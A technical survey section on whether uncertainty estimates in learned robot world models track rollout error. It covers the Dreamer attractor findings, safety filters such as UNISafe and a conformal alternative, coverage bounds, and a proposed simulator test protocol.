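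Physical knowledge can support assumptions that driving data cannot. To justify assuming that the friction coefficient never falls below 0.1, engineers can pour soap on a sample of the warehouse's concrete and measure how far a wheel slides, rather than wait for a spill. An afternoon of these measurements may be enough to justify the bound, even though millions of runs on dry concrete would not be.

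## How uncertainty estimates perform in learned world models

Most of the experiments described so far scored one prediction at a time. In a rollout, the model's inputs are its own earlier outputs, so an uncertainty estimate that works on recorded data may fail after a few dozen steps. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement keeps up with a world model's error as the rollout gets longer.

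### Disagreement over 50 imagined steps

The study examined the world model from Dreamer, a popular method that trains a policy on imagined experience. The model compresses each camera image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers with no assigned physical meaning, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. While the robot is running, an encoder corrects the latent state with each new image, but an imagined rollout has no new images to correct it.

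Berger and colleagues trained such models on four simulated tasks (swinging a pole upright on a cart, and making three different bodies run or hop), with five random seeds per task. They trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state and used the networks' disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions. They replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator to find the true positions.

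When the model started from familiar states, its position error grew while disagreement stayed low and flat. When it started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the same level as for familiar ones, while the error also grew. A variant with discrete latent states behaved the same way. When the encoder received an image at every step, predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved over time from unfamiliar ones, so the problem arises when the model runs without images to correct it.

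The experiment's design explains part of the fall in disagreement. The unfamiliar starting states had the highest disagreement available, so later values would usually be lower through regression to the mean. The same effect should have raised disagreement after the familiar starting states, where it was lowest, but disagreement stayed flat there while the error grew.

### The attractor

Berger and colleagues attribute the result to an *attractor*, a region of latent space that has plenty of training data and draws rollouts towards it. Suppose a simulated runner starts in the middle of a fall, a situation that the training data hardly cover. Most training sequences show normal running, so within a few steps the model may predict that the runner is running normally again. All five networks predict normal running well, so they agree, even though the runner in the simulator is still on the ground.

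The evidence for this mechanism is visual. When the researchers reduced the latent states to two dimensions and drew the model's predicted movements as arrows, rollouts from unfamiliar starts joined the main flow. They describe this as an observation, not a definitive finding. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) partly checks this in another family of models. Predicted futures also drew together and moved towards the training data, but the results did not establish the full attractor pattern the study had specified in advance. A clearer result from the study is that disagreement had a rank correlation with the error of 0.68 on data from the usual policy, but only 0.03 when the actions were random.

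Even a perfect measure of one-step error can fall while a rollout drifts further from reality. Disagreement at step 30 concerns only the prediction made from the imagined state at that step. The error in that prediction is the term $e$ in the Lipschitz bound, but the gap between imagined and true states also includes error left from earlier steps. If the one-step error is 20 millimetres at an unfamiliar start and 1 millimetre at each of the next 49 steps, and $L = 1$, the gap can reach 69 millimetres while the latest one-step error is 1 millimetre. A verifier could still use disagreement by adding it up along the rollout, provided that it bounded the one-step error in metres.

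An attractor makes that calculation easy to get wrong. Because it pulls imagined states together, the model's Lipschitz constant might be 0.95 even if the constant of the true dynamics is 1.05. The bound that uses the model's constant requires the one-step error at the states the robot actually visits, but disagreement along a rollout is measured at imagined states. Combining 0.95 with an error of 1 millimetre at imagined states would wrongly limit the gap after 50 steps to 18 millimetres. The valid calculation for imagined states uses 1.05 and gives a limit of 210 millimetres.

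Ensemble disagreement seems to work better in models that predict the physical state directly, such as joint angles and speeds. In these models, a wrong prediction tends to lead to a state unlike the training data, where the networks differ more, so disagreement grows with the error. Berger and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this, and show an example with a simulated running cheetah. When the ensemble started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high. Their own comparison illustrates the difference with example rollouts in one environment but does not measure it.

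Some methods use disagreement between predictions to decide when to stop a rollout. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), for example, trains a robot's world model with five prediction heads, each on its own random sample of the data, and ends a rollout when their disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold. This rule is sensible if disagreement rises with the error. In the Dreamer experiments, disagreement fell as the error grew, so the rule would have let a bad rollout continue.

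### Overestimated rewards

Berger and colleagues also compared the models' predicted rewards with the simulator's rewards for the same actions, using 1,000 starting states for each trained model. The rollouts systematically overestimated the reward, but the predictions were accurate when the models received an image at every step.

The researchers suggest that the attractors coincide with high-reward behaviour, which is plausible because a policy that improves during training fills the data with successful runs. The same bias would be dangerous in a safety proof. If the model tends to predict that a stumbling robot will recover, its estimated harm probability $\hat p$ is too low, and the verifier would not widen the margin to compensate because disagreement is also low.

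### UNISafe, a filter that avoids high disagreement

Some safety systems already act on disagreement in latent space. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that checks each action before a robot takes it. A learned value function estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the value of the predicted next state is too low, a fallback policy takes over.

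The value function learns from rollouts in the world model, so it inherits the model's errors. In one example, a car in a rollout drives into a hazard that was missing from the training data, then reappears in a safe place. UNISafe therefore treats any transition with high disagreement as a failure, so the fallback policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. Its measure of disagreement resembles the mutual information from the entropy decomposition, but uses a different form of entropy that is quick to compute for normal distributions.

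Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from familiar trajectories. In the block task below, it guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, at most 5% of the steps in a new familiar trajectory exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms, but not how often the filter accepts a wrong prediction or how wrong an accepted prediction can be.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

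| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Value function without disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a measure that mixes in aleatoric uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

Filtering by disagreement prevented a third of the failures that remained with the simpler filter. The filter in the last row does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so it also reacts to noise and interrupts the robot far more often. These results are good evidence that disagreement can identify hazards missing from the training data.

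The result depends heavily on the threshold. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe, and this rose to 56% when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3. They acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong on familiar inputs and that the ensemble, as a separate module, may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. They also acknowledge that their method assumes no unknown disturbances during operation.

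### A slippery zone

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, removed the last of those assumptions. They trained a Dreamer model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and can only steer. In the test, the car entered a slippery zone near an obstacle, where it moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed. A map of the score over positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone.

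This is a concept shift, like the soapy floor. The positions and steering commands were familiar, and networks trained before the zone existed all predicted the old speed. Disagreement between them did not reveal the change, because no score computed from unchanged inputs can.

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the model's prediction error directly. At each step, it compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder infers from the new image, and draws a ball around the next prediction. Adaptive conformal inference sets the ball's radius from recent errors, up to a fixed cap. The filter then searches the ball for the state with the lowest safety value and switches to the fallback policy if that value is too low. When the car entered the zone, the measured error rose sharply, and the fallback policy steered the car away in time.

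ACoFi, a third kind of filter, adapts its threshold according to how consistent the value function is with its own later estimates. It failed because the value function had learned from the same wrong model and remained consistent with it, so ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car had sped up.

### Where disagreement did better

In a second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Without any deliberate shift, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures. They then created two kinds of mismatch by changing the length of a model step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, and by giving the model images up to four steps old. Under these shifts, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters but left many tasks unfinished. Its score kept crossing the threshold, and each time the fallback policy took over, until the arm stalled.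 Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, though it also left more tasks unfinished than it had without the shifts.

The stalled arm counts in favour of disagreement, because the arm can retry an unfinished task but can't undo toppling a vase. But a filter that stopped the arm at random would also prevent some accidents, so the low failure rate is weak evidence that the disagreement score is accurate.

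The hardware test separates the kinds of shift more clearly. A robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal recorded 20 runs that failed and 20 that succeeded, then replayed them all with each of four filters, for a total of 480 replays. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the recorded action jerked the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, while the other two largely failed. When the images were ten steps old (two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. In the example they show in detail, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold.

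The networks disagreed about the jerk because it was an unfamiliar action. The old images looked normal but no longer matched the present. As with the car, the networks' disagreement revealed the unusual input but not the changed relation between input and outcome.

### What the coverage theorem allows

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the latent error exceeds the radius. Let $\delta$ be the target miss rate of the adaptive method, $\gamma$ its step size, $\delta_{\text{cap}}$ the share of steps in a calibration run that may exceed the cap, and $T$ the number of steps. The share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius is then at most

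$$\delta + \delta_{\text{cap}} + \frac{\max(\delta, 1-\delta) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

The simulated arm used $\delta = 0.2$, $\delta_{\text{cap}} = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. Over 100 steps this gives

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0.8 + 0.05}{0.05 \times 100} = 0.47$$

so the theorem allows the error to exceed the radius on 47 of 100 steps, and even this limit holds with only 95% confidence. In a very long run the last term vanishes, but 30% remains. The hardware settings are looser still, at 62% over 100 steps with 75% confidence. The running example needs a miss rate of 1 in 10 million.

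The true miss rate may be far below these limits, and smaller values of $\delta$ would tighten them but make the robot more cautious. The cap is harder to fix because its term is valid only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, a condition that a shift can easily violate. If a new floor pushed every error above the cap, the ball would miss at every step, because the adaptive method could not widen it past the cap.

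Cao and Bansal state that their filter reacts to errors after they occur and gives no formal safety guarantee. They also point out that the filter can break exchangeability because its recovery actions may be missing from the calibration data.

The radius also has no physical unit. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) warn that one latent state may be physically possible while a nearby one is not, and that a learned model can give impossible states a high likelihood. A ball in latent space may therefore include impossible futures and leave out realistic ones. They instead build a set of predictions that are statistically close to the model's own, exclude those that an OOD detector rejects, and calibrate the set's size. With a robot arm, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%, but a verifier would still need to translate the set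 into metres.

### Evidence that the errors are predictable

Hansen and Wang (2026) are more hopeful in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks, and argue that its errors are mainly due to missing data. They use three signals from the model to warn of errors. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much a prediction still changes during the last stages of its computation, and the third is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. They divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three.

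On 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout error. The signals also responded to new environments. On ten tasks not in the training data, the image-conversion signal was about three times as high as on familiar tasks, and the predicted images were far worse. Hansen and Wang then collected 50 new trajectories per task by steering towards situations where this signal was high. After further training, the signal fell back to its familiar level and the predictions improved greatly.

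Hansen and Wang pooled sequences from 200 tasks, some much harder to predict than others, while Berger and colleagues tracked step by step when individual rollouts went wrong. A signal could reach a high correlation on the pooled sequences by identifying the hard tasks, without detecting when a particular rollout fails. The 9,000 sequences also came from the tasks the model was trained on. The new tasks looked different, but no test changed the dynamics while keeping the images familiar.

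Hansen and Wang also tested whether the three signals could identify tasks on which the rollout was no better than repeating the last frame. The signals had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, but a simple baseline that used only the amount of motion in the scene did about as well (0.93). The signals had a clearer advantage at identifying tasks where the model ignored the robot's actions (0.87 to 0.89, against 0.80 for motion). The researchers note that their results may not carry over to larger models or real robots.

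Other groups train the world model to output uncertainty estimates instead of estimating uncertainty afterwards. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) does this for a model that generates video of robot arms, with a confidence value for each small part of every frame. The estimates were calibrated within the training distribution and could be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Neither result shows that the estimates remain calibrated under dataset shift.

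Wan et al. (2026), in *Learning to Be Uncertain*, address the flat uncertainty that Berger and colleagues observed. They train a model to become less certain the further it predicts into the future, and the model then performed significantly better on several sets of control tasks. Uncertainty that grows with the horizon is better than uncertainty that stays flat, but a growth rate learned from data on dry concrete will be too low for a soapy surface.

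### The size of the stated uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can rank errors well and still be much too small. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured this in a published world model for robots. Over rollouts of 368 steps, the mean error was 7.9 times the mean predicted standard deviation. If the errors were normally distributed and the predictions correct, the ratio would be about 0.80, so the predicted standard deviations were roughly ten times too small.

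The figure comes from only four trajectories. With 20 trajectories, the ratio was 11.7 over the first 100 steps, which made the model look worse. The small sample had also made the uncertainty estimates look worse than they were, suggesting that they did no better than chance over short horizons. Because the steps within a run are so closely related, collecting thousands of steps from a few runs doesn't make up for having so few runs.

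### A test for rollouts

None of these studies alone tests what a verifier has to know, but their methods combine into a test that would. It requires a simulator whose dynamics engineers can change:

1. Freeze the world model, the policy that will be deployed, and the rule that turns the uncertainty estimate into a radius in metres.
2. Start the model and the simulator in the same state. Let the policy act in the model for the length of a full run, then replay its actions in the simulator, as Berger and colleagues did.
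3. Repeat the run the other way round, with the policy acting in the simulator and the model predicting the result of the same actions.
4. At every step, record the distance between the predicted and the true physical state next to the stated radius.
5. Do all of this with familiar and unfamiliar inputs, each with the original and with changed dynamics.

The two directions reveal different faults. Running the policy in the model exposes policy-induced shift, because the policy will find the places where the model is too optimistic. When the policy runs in the simulator, it reacts to what really happens, as it will in use. If the model has latent states, engineers also need a decoder. The decoder's error adds to the recorded distance, so they should measure that error separately on ordinary images.

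The last step gives four conditions, and the existing experiments cover them unevenly:

| | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | Berger and colleagues' familiar starts: disagreement flat while the error grew | The slippery zone: disagreement below the alarm threshold |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Berger and colleagues' unfamiliar starts: disagreement high at first, then normal | No clean test in these studies |

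The main score should be whole-trajectory coverage, reported with the size of the radius. Reporting the first step at which the radius fails also helps, because a proof can remain valid for shorter plans. If all failures occur after step 40, a robot that measures its position every 30 steps may still be safe.

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* separates evidence about a model's predictions from evidence about plans, executed behaviour and long-term operation, and warns that success at one level does not establish success at another. Better calibration, for instance, does not prove safer planning. The tables above show successes and failures in behaviour, whereas the proposed test checks the predictions that a proof takes as input. The survey also lists conditions that a safety evaluation should state, including the training and test distributions, the model version, the planning horizon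 and the assumed disturbances. Without them, readers can't compare the conditions behind a coverage figure with those in a particular warehouse.

Meeting the running budget would take about 30,000 independent runs without a miss in each condition. That is 30 million simulated steps, 30 times as many as Berger and colleagues used to train each model, which is feasible in a simple simulator but not on hardware. Even if a filter had rescued all 20 of the failing tomato throws in one condition, its failure rate there could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence.
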